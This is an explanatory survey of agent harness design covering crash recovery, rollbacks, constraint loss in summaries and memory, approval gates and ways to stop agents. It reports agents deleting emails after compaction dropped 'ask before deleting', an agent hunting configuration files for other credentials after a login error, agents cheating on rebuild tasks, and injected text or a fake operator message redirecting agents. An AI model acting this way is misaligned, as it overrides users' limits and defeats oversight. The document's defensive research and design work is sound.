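If the supplier takes orders only by email and nobody has replied, the harness can only ask a person, who can telephone the supplier. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly cautious prototype that sits between an agent and its tools. After a crash, the prototype resends an action that has already gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If it can't tell how far a set of commands got, it leaves the case for manual review. That is a sensible default for orders and payments, because asking a person is usually less trouble than dealing with 500 unwanted bearings. The harness can retry a harmless action, such as downloading a price list, without asking.

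### Two copies of one session

A harness that appears to have crashed may still be running. Suppose a monitor receives no signal from a harness for five minutes and starts a replacement, but the original had only lost its network connection and continues working once it reconnects. Two copies of the agent now write to the same session, and both may place the order. A user who clicks "resume" twice can cause the same problem.

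Khan tested this by having several processes resume the same paused run at the same time, with an action due after the pause. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the action. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten attempts. The framework's saved state looked like that of a normal run, and Khan could count the duplicates only because the test kept a separate record of each action.

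A lock can prevent this. Before doing anything else, each process tries to claim the paused run in a shared database that accepts only one claim. When Khan added such a lock, one process continued and the rest stopped before acting.

A lock on the pause won't stop an old process that was already past it. Van Dongen solves this by numbering the attempts and having the log reject entries from any attempt except the latest. This protects the log, but the old process may still have an order on its way to the supplier. A stable identifier covers that case too, provided both copies use the one saved in the log.

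### New code in the middle of a run

A run that waits three weeks for a delivery may resume under different code. Van Dongen gives the example of a fraud detection tool whose old version scores transactions from 0 to 10 and whose new version scores them from 0 to 100. An agent receives a 10, the strongest possible warning, from the old version. Before the agent acts, the developers release the new version, and the model now sees a tool description with a maximum score of 100. The agent then reads the 10 as a sign that the transaction is safe, and nothing crashes or logs an error.

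Replay also requires the new code to match the old log. If a developer adds a credit check before the order, the program will try to look up the credit check's result where the log has the order's result. A good runtime will detect the mismatch and stop, which is inconvenient but much safer than continuing with the wrong result.

Van Dongen recommends version pinning, under which each run finishes on the code it started with and only new runs use the new release. Developers have to keep old versions available for as long as the longest run lasts. Pinned runs also keep the bugs in their old code, so a team that fixes a dangerous bug needs a way to stop the affected runs or deliberately move them to the new code.

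### What a rollback leaves behind

After a crash, the aim is to lose as little work as possible. A rollback discards work on purpose, usually because the agent has made a mistake, and returns files, conversation and other state to an earlier checkpoint. It can restore only what the checkpoint contains. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that agent frameworks such as LangGraph save the agent's logical state, including its messages and progress, but restoring that state can't undo what the agent's commands did to the operating system.

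That gap matters a great deal for agents that run commands. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) crashed agents once during each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Restoring only the conversation led to a correct recovery in 8–13% of tasks. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28–42%, but processes the agent had started, such as a database server, could still be missing. Their own system, also called Crab, restored running processes too where necessary and recovered correctly every time.

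A live model sometimes notices that something is missing and tries to repair it. An earlier test on 50 tasks compared live agents with a mechanical replay of the original commands. With only the conversation restored, live agents solved 28% of the tasks and the replay solved 6%, so the repairs seem to have helped. With the files restored too, live agents solved 34% and the replay solved 48%, because some repairs disturbed the environment further. An incomplete rollback can therefore lead the agent to improvise a series of fixes that nobody asked for.

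Saving everything after every turn would avoid this, but with 96 sandboxes on one machine it made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Most of these saves are unnecessary because more than 75% of turns, such as those that only read a file, change nothing worth saving. The text of a command rarely shows whether it will change anything. For example, a command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints a line or deletes a folder. Crab therefore monitors the operating system during each turn and saves only the kind of state that changed. Even with one crash per task, its running time stayed within 1.9% of a crash-free run. *Planarian* (2026) likewise combines a snapshot of the files with a checkpoint of the running processes.

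Even an exact copy of the machine's state may not match the outside world when it is restored. *Safe to Resume?* tested five recovery systems on 347 tasks each. It restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in every run and looked for five kinds of failure, several of which could occur in the same run.

| What goes wrong | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the work depends on | The agent remembers checking a configuration file, but the harness has rebuilt that file from an old template | 67.2% |
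| The restored parts come from different moments | The conversation shows that the tests passed, but the code is from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list still includes an employee who has left | 11.4% |
| The agent makes a different choice the second time | A random selection of tests misses a fault that the first selection caught | 67.7% |
| An outside action survives, but the record of it doesn't | A new password stays active and nobody knows it exists | 2.3% |

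These rates are high, but they count mismatches that could alter a task's outcome, and many would do no harm in practice. The rate for an agent that buys things is probably higher than 2.3%, because most test tasks used local files and few involved outside services. Saving the whole machine eliminated the first two failures in these tests, but it can't eliminate the others because they depend on the outside world or on the model's next choice.

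A checkpoint also can't unsend a message. Cordon therefore holds messages, payments and other outside actions in an outbox while the agent works on a private copy of the files. At the end, it checks the task as a whole, then either releases the actions or cancels them. Until then, the task can be rolled back without any outside effects. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Cordon caught the risky action in all 45 workflows, compared with 14 for a set of checks based on existing defences. The researchers wrote those workflows to contain the kind of risk Cordon checks for, so it would probably do less well on real work. An outbox is also less suited to tasks that need replies along the way. The purchasing agent can hold its order until the end, but it has to send its requests for quotes straight away to get prices to compare.

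### Deleted text that still affects the model

The least visible leftover is on the server that runs the model. To save time, the server can store its intermediate calculations in a key-value cache, so that the next model call processes only new text. Suppose an agent reads a malicious document, and the application rejects that part of the work and deletes it from the conversation. If the server keeps the old cache, the model still works from calculations that include the document.

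Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this changes what an agent does. Their agent had to send a sensitive file to an approved finance desk. A document, tool result or user message named a different recipient during a part of the work that the application later discarded. Zhang and Yang then asked for the final decision twice with identical new text, once using the leftover cache and once using a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation.

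With the leftover cache, the agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases. With a rebuilt cache, it never did. Two of the seven models failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none. Even text that mentioned the other recipient without telling the agent to use it changed the decision in 7 of 21 cases. When the researchers replaced the malicious words in the cache with the same number of neutral ones, all 25 failures disappeared, which is strong evidence that the deleted words caused them.

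The result applies only to servers that keep a session's cache after the application has discarded part of the conversation. Many servers avoid this problem because they reuse a cache only when its text exactly matches the start of the new request. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave, so the 25 cases don't show how often this happens in products. They do show that a rollback can remove content from the transcript but leave it in the cache. Telling the model to distrust rejected content didn't eliminate the problem. The reliable solution is to rebuild the cache, cut it back to the point of the rollback or restore an earlier copy.

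After a rollback, an agent's long-term memory may also no longer match the restored files and conversation. If the agent saved a false fact before the rollback and the harness restores only the files and conversation, a later session may retrieve that fact and act on it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that every rollback leave a record of which versions of the files, conversation and memory it restored, which server cache corresponds to them, and which outside actions had already taken effect. If a provider doesn't reveal its cache, the record should state that. The harness has to keep these records where a rollback can't change them.

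### What a person should see at a resume point

When a run resumes after a crash, a long wait or a rollback, the person responsible for it needs a short account of where things stand. The harness should build this account from the event log and fresh checks, not from the agent's own notes. For the purchasing agent, the account might look like this:

| What to show | Example | Where it comes from |
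|---|---|---|
| Steps done | Three suppliers sent quotes, and the manager approved $4.10 per bearing on 3 March | Log entries that have a result |
| Outcomes unknown | The harness ordered 500 bearings at 14:02 and received no reply; a search at 14:20 found no matching order | Log entries that have a request but no result |
| Facts that have changed | The supplier's price is now $4.60, and the harness has moved to a new version | A comparison of saved values with current ones |

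The screen should list unknown outcomes first, because a wrong guess about them does the most damage. For each one, it should show the request's identifier, the time it was sent and the result of any search, so that the person can call the supplier and resolve it in a few minutes. A bare question like "Retry?" could lead the person to click "yes" and place a second order.

Changed facts are harder to collect, because the harness has to identify which facts to compare. *Safe to Resume?* reviewed 12 recovery systems and found none with a general way to recheck every outside fact that restored work depends on. It also found 1,357 places in its test runs where the saved state relied on vague references, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A note that the agent accepted "$4.10 at 14:00 on 3 March" can be checked against the supplier's website three weeks later, but a note that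 it accepted "the current price" can't. Rechecking everything would be impractical, so the harness should start with the facts behind the next action that would be hard to undo. Here those are the price, the stock level and whether the manager's approval still applies, since it may have expired or already been used.

After a rollback, the person also needs to know what the harness did not restore. If the harness restored Monday's files but left the agent's memory as it was on Wednesday, the agent may rely on a conclusion it drew from files that no longer exist.

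If every outcome is known and nothing relevant has changed, the harness can resume without a person and save the account for later. If it is unclear whether the order went through, the harness can hold that order and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the bearings arriving.

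## How do instructions and limits get lost during a long run?

Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a mailbox over several days and to "ask before deleting." Unless the harness enforces that second instruction, it is only a few words in the text that the harness sends to the model and keeps rebuilding. Those words can lose their influence as the context grows, then drop out of a summary, a memory entry or the start of a new session, even though the user never withdrew the instruction.

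### In a growing context

An instruction that is prominent in a short prompt becomes one line among thousands after a few hundred tool results. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters with a set of tests called ConPACT. They put a user's constraint at the start of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens, then asked the model to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that broke it.

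A model can become much less likely to follow an instruction even while the instruction is still in its context. In conversations involving tools, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant action 65% of the time when the constraint appeared earlier in the conversation, compared with 46% when it was never stated. With a shorter history and the constraint placed just before the question, the model complied about 98% of the time.

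### In the summary

Compaction can then remove the instruction. Anthropic's default prompt for the summary calls for the current state, the next steps and anything else that would help the model continue, but doesn't mention constraints. An agent can keep sorting email without the instruction "ask before deleting", so a summary that omits it may still look complete.

Wang and colleagues recreated the OpenClaw inbox case with a gpt-oss-120b agent. They asked it to suggest emails to delete but not to delete anything until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the constraint. The researchers used OpenClaw's own compaction prompt, which includes a heading for constraints and preferences, so a heading alone isn't enough to preserve them.

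Repeating the constraint straight after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Repeating the constraint after such a summary gives the agent contradictory instructions.

In the main ConPACT tests, compaction kept an average of 17% of constraints across chat, tool use and research. That average gives equal weight to eight very different methods, including two that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The open-weight models that wrote summaries kept about 9% on average, while GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, though on longer conversations and fewer cases. With one prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in the research conversations but under 7% in the chats.

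Losses in everyday use may be much lower. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints and found that 81% survived the next summary. But the losses depended heavily on the type of constraint:

| Type of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
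| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent that forgets what it is building can usually find out by reading its files, but a prohibition that the user typed into the chat may not be recorded anywhere else. Unfortunately, an instruction like "ask before deleting" is much closer to the last two types than to the first.

Losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the previous one. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch and put three rules against cheating in the opening message. On average, the first summary was missing 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

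If the harness keeps a full event log, the user's original words are still in it, but an agent that doesn't know an instruction is missing has little reason to search for it.

### Does a missing rule change what the agent does?

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence on this than the rebuilding runs, which can't settle the question because the agents that cheated had begun before the first summary. The study gave seven models rules such as "never email anyone outside the company", and later asked them to do what the rules forbade. No model broke a rule that was visible in a fairly short context, but after one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs.

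To check the cause, Chen edited a summary by hand. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke rules in 7–13% of runs, but GLM broke them in 53% when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek. A team that uses a cheaper model to write the summaries should therefore test that model too.

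Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as spending limits and restrictions on email recipients, but by only 6 points for rules against obvious harms, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Training already makes models reluctant to do such things, but it doesn't teach them that a particular user wants to approve every newsletter deletion.

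### Placeholders instead of summaries

Most of a coding agent's context is tool output. In preliminary tests for *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), it made up about 84% of an average turn. A harness can therefore save a lot of space by replacing old output with a placeholder, such as a note that eight lines were omitted, and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged.

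The researchers compared placeholders with summarisation on 500 programming tasks, using five model configurations. The two methods' success rates were within one percentage point of each other in four configurations, and placeholders did five points better in the fifth. Placeholders were also cheaper in four of the five. With the strongest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 54.8% of tasks at $0.61 per task using placeholders, and 53.8% at $0.64 using summaries. When the context was left to grow, it solved 53.4% at $1.29.

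Shah and Kathrotia take this as a sign that rewriting, not shortening, makes constraints disappear. The experiment can't show that, because both methods kept the user's original request in full. Shortening alone can also lose constraints. In the ConPACT tests, a method that kept only the five most recent turns preserved almost none of the constraints from the start of the conversation. It matters most that the harness keeps the user's own words, which it does when it uses placeholders.

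An agent can reread a file whose contents the harness has removed from its context, but it can't retake yesterday's screenshot of a web page that has since changed. Clearing old tool results also only slows the context's growth, so a sufficiently long run will still need a summary. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a harness that clears old tool results first, then summarises older turns if necessary, and places the agent's original mandate ahead of the summary.

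### In memory

Some agents also keep a long-term memory. A model condenses each conversation into short notes, and the harness retrieves the relevant ones in later sessions. The model can leave the user's instruction out of the notes. It can also record someone else's words as if they were the user's. For example, an agent might read a web guide that recommends deleting promotional emails without asking. If the note says only "delete promotional emails without asking", the agent can't tell in a later session that the advice came from a website.

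Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both conversations of each pair. In one, the user stated the claim, and in the other, it came from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, such as a tool result or the agent's own suggestion. They then tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models.

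In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave a claim more authority than its source justified. The remaining combination avoided this only by saving none of the unauthorised claims. On average, an unauthorised claim was saved with too much authority in 17.8% of cases, saved with its proper limits in 8.2% and not saved in the other 74%. Claims that came directly from the user were also lost in 38.5% of cases, so memory isn't a dependable place to keep an instruction such as "ask before deleting".

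Zhan and colleagues gave agents notes without sources and a task that depended on those notes. The agents couldn't tell from the notes whether the user had authorised the action, and they took it in 50.3% of cases where the user hadn't authorised it and 49.4% of cases where the user had.

### In a new session

A new session starts with an empty context, to which the harness adds standing instructions. Claude Code, for example, reads them from a file called CLAUDE.md. If the user typed "ask before deleting" only in last week's chat and no memory recorded it, the new session doesn't have that instruction. Putting it in the file solves this problem, because the harness loads the file in every new session. But the file is only text, and the model may not follow it.

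*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and identified 870 security rules. Claude Code had a matching built-in control for only 4–16% of them, depending on how exact the match had to be. The other 84–96% depended on the model to follow them unless the team wrote its own check, such as a hook. These figures describe what Claude Code can enforce without extra code and don't show how many teams had turned the controls on. Most of the files came from new and little-known projects.

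These controls can only partly enforce "ask before deleting." Claude Code can require approval for a particular command, which is enough for a rule like "commit and push only when asked." But an agent can delete things through many commands, scripts and web requests, as the PocketOS case showed. Other rules depend on facts that the permission system can't check. Yan's example is a rule that lets an agent delete a team only after all its members have shut down. A rule reads the same in the file whether or not a control enforces it, so its author may easily assume that writing it was enough.

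### Pinning constraints

The easiest remedy is to tell the summarising model to preserve constraints. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the chat conversations, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another, but most of the constraints were still lost.

Keeping constraints in a separate list worked far better. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting constraint into the list, which the harness attached to the summary. This kept 90–95% of constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. Constraints on actions, the group that best fits "ask before deleting", were the hardest to catch, with 88% caught. The method also has no step for removing a constraint, so an agent might keep asking for permission after the user has told it to stop.

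In Chen's tests, the pinned rule took only about 47 tokens, no model broke it after ordinary compaction, and agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. But when a fake operator message cancelled the rule, agents broke it in 17% of runs. Marking the rule as one that no message could override reduced this only to 10%.

Shah and Kathrotia propose a further check after every summary. A model compares the summary with each pinned constraint, and if one is missing, ordinary code then blocks or repairs the summary. The harness should build the list of constraints from the user's messages before the agent reads outside material, so that a web page can't alter it. Each check requires another model call, and nobody has measured its cost or accuracy on real failures. In 240 simulated runs, simple comparisons by code detected 91.7% of a wider set of faults, and adding model checks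 raised this to 98.3%. The simple comparisons missed only constraints that had been lost through paraphrasing.

The inbox experiment suggests that this check should look for contradictions as well as omissions. A summary that describes the task as "delete spam" needs correcting even if "ask before deleting" appears just below it. The harness should also log each summary so that a reviewer can find the one that lost the instruction.

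### Labelling memories

The equivalent remedy for memories is to store a label with each note that shows what the note may authorise. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, correct labels reduced unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 5.8%. Mentioning the source in the note's text reduced them only to 40.5%, and using both methods reduced them to 2.7%.

A harness has to assign the labels itself, which takes another model call and can go wrong. In a test of the full process, a model's labels agreed with the reference labels for 98.7% of notes and gave too much authority to 0.6%. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% of cases to none. Success on authorised tasks stayed low, at about 40%, partly because labels can't restore facts that the memory never recorded.

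### Enforcing limits in code

Pins and labels both rely on the model to obey what it reads. When an action is hard to reverse, having the harness enforce the limit is safer. For the mailbox, the harness can use a hook like the one that could have saved Yue's inbox. The hook should look for the user's approval in a store outside the prompt, so that the agent can't approve its own request by writing that the user agreed. If the job doesn't require deletion, the user can give the agent a tool that only archives.

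The harness also has to control who can loosen its limits. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to harness design, recommends checking prohibitions before permissions. The safest arrangement it describes lets only the user's own settings grant an agent more power, so a project file written by someone else can't. This is less convenient, because people who relied on a project's shared permissions must approve each command until they write their own.

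Some limits also make agents less useful. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) tested security controls in six coding harnesses. Cutting off the network and allowing agents only to read files reduced successful attacks, but agents completed far fewer tasks. Restricting agents to a list of approved commands barely reduced task success, and blocking a list of dangerous commands slightly improved it. Some attacks still succeeded by routes that a control didn't cover. A mailbox hook has the same weakness if the agent can also delete emails through a browser.

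Code works best for enforcing limits that have a clear test, such as whether the user has approved a deletion. An instruction like "don't pester the suppliers" requires judgement, so it is more practical to pin it in the agent's context.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Anthropic argues that harnesses contain assumptions about what models can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. Its context resets, for example, became obsolete with Claude Opus 4.5. Pinned constraints might seem likely to become obsolete too.

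Some results support this. In the program-rebuilding tests, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 of the three rules on average, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, but three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend. Larger context windows also help because they make summaries less frequent. When the researchers raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the GPT models went from 15–28 compactions per run to two or fewer. Longer tasks will require more compactions, which will offset some of that reduction.

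Results for a single model can also change with the harness. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in Chen's main test, but it broke one in 14 of 20 runs when it used a ready-made summarising component from LangMem, a memory library for agents. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may lose far fewer constraints, but these studies only tested models released by about the middle of 2026.

Even so, there is good reason to treat pinned constraints differently from context resets. The resets compensated for a habit of finishing early, which Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked. A pinned constraint supplies information, and no model can follow an instruction that isn't in its context. Better summaries would make such omissions rarer, but a single omission can be enough to lose a mailbox, and preventing it takes only 47 tokens. A limit in code also helps because it still applies when the model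 has read the instruction and ignores it.

Teams shouldn't rely on task scores to decide which parts of a harness are safe to remove. GPT-5.4 scored about as well with frequent compaction as with rare compaction, even though its summaries were losing more than half the rules. A better test is to give the agent a harmless rule at the start, force ten compactions and then ask for something the rule forbids. Teams should repeat this test whenever they change the model or the summary prompt.

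## How can a person approve, redirect or stop an agent from a distance?

A hook can hold a deletion until the user approves it, but in an unattended run the user may be asleep or travelling. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes a manager who takes two days to approve a price. The harness therefore has to be able to send a question and wait days for the answer, and the person needs controls that work from a phone or another computer.

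### How an approval gate works

An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person decides on it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who use the company's hosting platform, describe most of the steps. For the agent that buys bearings, a complete gate would work like this:

1. The model requests an order for 500 bearings at $4.10 each. The harness recognises the ordering tool as one that needs approval, so it doesn't run it.
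2. The harness saves the whole request, along with the point the run has reached.
3. It shuts down the process, so that nothing has to stay running during the wait.
4. It notifies the manager and shows the exact supplier, quantity and price.
5. The manager approves, edits or refuses the order. The harness records who decided and when.
6. A new process loads the saved request and checks that the circumstances still hold.
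7. It sends the order, or returns the refusal and the manager's reason to the model, which can then look for another supplier.

As after a crash, the harness should send the saved order in step 7 rather than ask the model to rewrite it. If the manager edits the order, the edited version becomes the saved one. The harness should also apply its ordinary limits to that version, so that a manager who types 5,000 by mistake doesn't get past the spending limit.

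In the *Agent-First Tool API* design, the model immediately receives a reference number for the pending approval and can carry on with other tasks while it waits. A purchasing agent could collect quotes for screws while the manager decides whether to approve the bearings.

A simpler program would skip steps 2 and 3 and keep the question open in a running process. This works for waits of a few minutes. But according to Akka's *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?*, a software vendor's guide, a three-day wait spans several software releases in most organisations, and each release ends the waiting process. When the manager clicks "approve", nothing is left to receive the answer. Restarts can also reset timers, so Restate recommends timers that preserve their remaining time across restarts. Otherwise, a two-day deadline would never arrive in a service that restarts every night.

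### When nobody answers

Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after 4 hours and alerts a more senior manager after 24. In a separate example, the request expires after seven days and the run stops with an error. The harness should never treat silence as approval, since the person may not have seen the request.

Refusing by default can also do harm, because a factory without bearings may have to stop production. The deadline should therefore depend on when the delay starts to do harm. If the stock will last ten days and delivery takes five, someone has to decide within five days, and the harness should contact a deputy well before then. An answer that arrives after the deadline shouldn't trigger the order. The manager should see that the request has expired and be able to review a new one.

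### Approvals that go stale

Suppose the manager approves the bearings at $4.10, but the supplier has raised the price to $4.60 while the request was waiting. The order now costs $2,300 instead of the $2,050 the manager agreed to. Cloudflare's sample code goes straight from the approval to processing the expense, so a developer who copies it has to add the check in step 6.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a strict version of this check. The approval covers one exact result in one set of circumstances, and a change to the target, a value or the underlying state cancels it. If prices change every day, the manager would keep getting new requests. Letting the manager approve up to 500 bearings from this supplier at no more than $4.30 each would be more practical. The harness should include the price limit in the order if the supplier's system allows it, because the price could still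 rise between the check and the purchase.

The approver's authority can also change during the wait. A manager may change jobs, or the company may lower the spending limit. The harness should check current permissions just before it acts, since the saved request shows only the permissions in force when the agent asked.

### One approval, several executions

An approval can also cover more actions than the person intended. If the supplier's reply is lost, the model may request the approved order again. A gate that checks only whether the manager has approved such an order will then allow the duplicate.

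A common defence against an approval being used twice is a single-use token, an electronic permit that stops working after one use. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, explain how a payment can still be repeated. For example, a user approves one transfer of $500, the system issues a token, and the transfer succeeds, but the agent doesn't receive confirmation. The agent asks again, and the system issues a new token for the same approval, so a second $500 leaves the account even though each token was used only once.

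The researchers tested how often agents repeat such requests by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes. They made the outcome of each action uncertain in one of four ways.

| What the agent experienced | Runs in which it requested the same action again |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
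| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

Overall, agents repeated the request in 4,036 of 10,152 runs, or 39.8%. The researchers created the uncertainty in every run, so this isn't the rate in everyday use. Retrying after a timeout is often sensible. The fault lies in the permission system, which blocked every old token but issued a new one for every repeated request.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, counts executions in a database outside the prompt. Each record contains the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of executions allowed, b, which is usually one. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record and no additional permission. Before sending anything, the harness marks the execution as "prepared", in a step that only one process can complete. It also gives the request a stable identifier, which a new process reuses after a crash. This gives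 a chain of limits:

effects in the outside world ≤ executions started ≤ executions issued ≤ b

The database guarantees the second and third limits. The first holds only if the receiving service recognises the identifier and ignores duplicates. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted processes, such a service produced no duplicate effects, but a service that ignored the identifier did. An ordinary server database holding the same records worked just as well as CapLease, so a developer can adopt the lasting count without the rest of the design. Shah and Kathrotia add that the count must be stored where a rollback can't reset it, or restoring an old checkpoint would make a used approval valid again.

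The database also has to recognise repeated requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting a request or using another tool. In Xu and colleagues' tests, rules that translated equivalent calls into a standard form reduced the share of unrecognised repeats from 13.9% to 0.9%. But those rules wouldn't match an order for 500 bearings from a different supplier to the first order, because it is a different action. The harness should hold any new order for the same part until the outcome of the first is confirmed, and tell the manager why.

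In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) tested what a harness should do when both the permission and the outcome are in doubt. They scripted a single refund and interrupted it at different points. In some runs, the requester lost permission before the work resumed. They ran four recovery rules on LangGraph and on Temporal, a durable execution system, testing each rule 42 times on each system. The results were identical on both.

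| What the harness did after an interruption | Runs without a violation, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Sent the refund again with a new identifier | 30 |
| Checked current permission, then sent it again with a new identifier | 36 |
| Sent it again with the original identifier | 31 |
| Looked up the first request and never sent a second | 42 |

Checking permission didn't prevent duplicate refunds when the requester was still authorised. Reusing the identifier didn't prevent them when the payment service ignored it or no longer had a record of it, and it didn't establish whether the refund was still authorised. The fourth rule avoided every violation but left six refunds unresolved, which a person would have had to follow up. These results show that a harness needs to check separately whether an action is still authorised and what happened to the first request. The counts don't show how often real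 systems fail, because Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the rules, the simulated service and the checker themselves.

### Ways to stop an agent

A person who wants an agent to stop has at least four controls, and they do quite different things.

| Control | When it takes effect | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| A chat message | When the model next reads its messages, if it complies | A running agent |
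| An interrupt | At the next safe point, usually between two steps | A saved run that can continue later |
| Killing the process | Almost at once | Half-finished actions, and a replacement process |
| Revoking credentials | When outside services stop accepting them | A running agent, and requests already on their way |

A chat message is the weakest of these, as Yue found when she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". It is useful for redirecting an agent that is working normally, but an emergency stop shouldn't depend on the model complying.

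An interrupt is an instruction to the harness to finish or discard the current step, save the state and stop. Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume*, the documentation for an agent framework, distinguishes it from an abort, which ends the run permanently. After an interrupt, the user can resume the run with a new message, such as a request to focus on one part of a research question, so interrupts are a good way to redirect an agent as well as to pause it.

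A remote stop request must persist in storage. In an earlier version of Helix Agents, the server looked for the running agent in its own memory. If the agent was running in another process, the user got an error and the agent carried on. The current version writes the request to shared storage, and whichever process runs the agent finds it at the next checkpoint. If the agent doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the user gets a timeout message, but the request remains in force. A control panel should distinguish "stop requested" from "stopped", because someone who sees only an error may assume the request failed.

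*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* gives a good test for a stop: no new tool call or model request should begin afterwards. Its author's own harness failed at least part of the checklist item on stopping. The stop should also cancel any open approval requests. Otherwise, a manager who finds an old notification the next morning could approve an order for a stopped run.

Killing the process is faster, but a harness built to survive crashes may treat the kill as a crash and start a replacement. To prevent this, the person has to record the stop in the storage that the replacement reads. A scheduled agent also needs a recorded stop, because ending tonight's run doesn't cancel tomorrow's. The person should pause the schedule, check the queue for waiting jobs, and require someone to lift the stop explicitly before any of them can start.

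Revoking credentials works even when nobody can find the process. But it can't recall a request that an outside service has already accepted. In Marla and Bhatnagar's model, a refund could still go through after the requester had lost permission. An agent that loses access may also look for another way to get it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The PocketOS deletion began in a similar way. It is therefore best to stop the process as well as revoke its credentials.

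An agent can start helper agents, called sub-agents, that may keep working after their parent stops. Helix Agents passes an interrupt down to every running sub-agent and waits for each to reach a safe point before reporting that the parent has stopped. On some platforms, it also checks for an interrupt before starting a new sub-agent. The documented target for responding to an interrupt is under one second, but a few platforms respond only after the current step finishes. If that step is a two-hour test run, stopping could take two hours unless the tool checks for the interrupt.

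Any of these controls can interrupt an action partway through. Helix Agents discards unfinished changes to its own saved state, but that doesn't cancel an order that has already reached the supplier. After a stop, someone has to check the outcome of each request that has no recorded result. Marla and Bhatnagar's experiment included a separate read-only permission for this purpose that remained valid after the requester lost permission to make refunds. Real systems should have one too, because revoking every credential at once could leave nobody able to find out what the agent did.

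### Steering many agents from one screen

Before using any of these controls, someone responsible for a dozen agents has to decide which one needs attention. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that displays each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking on a desk opens a timeline, the agent's files and a log of its commands. If an agent is doing the wrong thing, the user can send a message that interrupts the current turn and redirects it. For a change that can wait, the user can edit the task description, which the agent reviews only after finishing its turn.

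Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and their accuracy was 93% instead of 80%, though one very low score on the existing dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy difference. Participants also received guidance on where to find the information. The study shows that people can look things up faster with AgentGUI, which matters when an alert arrives at night, but it didn't test whether they would notice a problem without being asked about it.

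AgentGUI also includes an automated manager, an AI model that compares an agent's files with its task and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. The researchers tested this with small models that had to produce 15 files from a set of simulated patient records. After one check by the manager, the smallest model's completion rate rose from 10% to 26%, and the largest model's rose from 92% to 98%. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the contents could have been wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people steering live agents, which is AgentGUI's main purpose.

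### Do people read what they approve?

These controls help only if people use them well, and much of the best evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which sells an agent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A plan also gives people more to disagree about, including matters of taste, but the gap suggests that they engage much more with a whole plan than with a single command.

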